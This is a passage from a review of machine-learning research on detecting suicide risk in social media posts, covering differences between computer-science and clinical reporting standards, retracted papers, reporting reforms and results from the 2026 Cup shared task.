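Woldegiorgis and colleagues suggest that the posts in their own dataset were probably messier and more challenging than the benchmark data, which is plausible. But their table still makes it easy to rank the 13 papers by accuracy. The table also lists each paper's weaknesses. Seven entries mention that the researchers used only text or left out images and other material, and five mention a lack of tests on other data or platforms. Only one, about missing manual annotation, concerns the labels.

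### What each discipline counts as a result

Computer scientists working on this subject mostly treat a more accurate prediction as a result in itself. Of the 75 papers in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 69 framed their question as classifying people or posts, and none used methods designed to find causes. Clinical psychologists more often want to know whether a measure is valid, or why some people become suicidal and others do not, and they cannot learn either from a higher score on an existing data set.

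The two groups also report performance differently. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC were the most common measures, while sensitivity, specificity and predictive values were very rare. Part of the difference is vocabulary, because recall is sensitivity and precision is positive predictive value. But specificity has no counterpart among the usual machine learning measures, and clinicians need it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

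For example, suppose two models each have 90% precision and 90% recall. The first was tested on a group in which half the people were cases, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the non-cases. The second was tested on a group in which only 5% were cases, and it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the non-cases. Both have an F1 of 0.90, so a reader who has only the F1 cannot tell that the first would raise about twenty times as many false alarms as the second in the same population.

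Reviews follow the same division. Abdulsalam and Alhothali looked for the best-performing algorithm for each platform and labelling method. García-Martínez and colleagues, who work in psychology, grouped studies by how they used concepts such as hopelessness and loneliness. Clinicians also see little of computer scientists' work in reviews that exclude conference papers. Researchers therefore have less reason to meet the other field's standards, since its reviewers may never read their work.

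### Retracted papers

Publication counts also include papers that publishers later retracted. In October 2023 Hindawi retracted *Machine Learning and Cloud-Based Knowledge Graphs to Recognize Suicidal Mental Tendencies*. It retracted four other papers that month, one on classifying mental illness on social media, one on telling types of mental illness apart, and two on depression. One of the depression papers used social networking sites, and the other also had problems with ethical approval or consent. In October 2026 Wiley, which owns Hindawi, retracted *Hybrid Recommender System for Mental Illness Detection in Social Media Using Deep Learning Techniques*.

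All six retracted papers came from one journal, *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*. The notices report signs of systematic manipulation of the publication process, including incoherent content, inappropriate citations and manipulated peer review. According to the 2023 notices, the publisher had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. Only one of the six titles mentions suicide, and one journal's retractions do not show how common such papers are elsewhere.

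### Attempts at reform

Chancellor and De Choudhury proposed 12 things that every paper should report, including how the researchers checked their labels, where the data came from, how they sampled people and dealt with bias, how they tuned the model and what kinds of mistakes it made. They also urged computer scientists to work with clinicians and to borrow methods such as controlled studies and randomised trials.

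Practice has changed unevenly. The organisers of the 2026 Cup required teams to submit their code and a report to be eligible for the final evaluation. All four entries discussed here kept each person's posts together when they tested their risk models, which prevents a common form of leakage. Yet Woldegiorgis and colleagues, also writing in 2026, acknowledge that they did not systematically record when they collected their posts. They also did not count how many suicidal posts lacked the keywords that guided their annotators. External validation remains scarce, as it was when Bernert and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested finished models in new settings.

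Some researchers have built psychological theory into their models. In a review of such work, García-Martínez and colleagues found that earlier studies mostly used emotional word counts or sets of related problems such as depression and loneliness, while studies from 2024 onwards more often tracked changes over time or combined several kinds of data. The review cannot show how common such models are, because it excluded models without psychological content. Hu and colleagues instead applied the Three-Step Theory, which explains how suicidal thoughts form, intensify and lead to action, only after training, to interpret their results.

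The 2026 Cup provides a better example of clinical knowledge improving a model's results. Shelat and colleagues gave a model the written definition of each factor from the annotators' manual and asked whether a post matched it. With the same model and training data, the F1 for factors rose from 0.380 to 0.617, a far larger gain than most purely technical changes produced. A similar approach did much worse than an ordinary word-labelling model at finding the supporting words, scoring 0.483 against 0.779. The manual did not define which words counted as evidence, so the model had only a general instruction to follow.

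Clinicians and psychologists have taken part since well before the Cups. *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* (Aladağ, Muderrisoglu and colleagues, 2018) had authors from departments of computer engineering, psychology and psychiatry. *Dictionaries and Decision Trees for the 2019 CLPsych Shared Task* (Iserman, Nalabandian and Ireland, 2019) was a competition entry from a psychology department. *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024), a 2024 Cup entry, had an author from a medical university.

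These examples do not show that such partnerships are now the norm. Five of the six organisers of the 2026 Cup are from a computing department, and the other is from a department of social and behavioural sciences. Clinical co-authors can improve the definitions and catch naive readings of posts, but in competitions that use anonymous Reddit posts, they cannot interview the people who wrote them.
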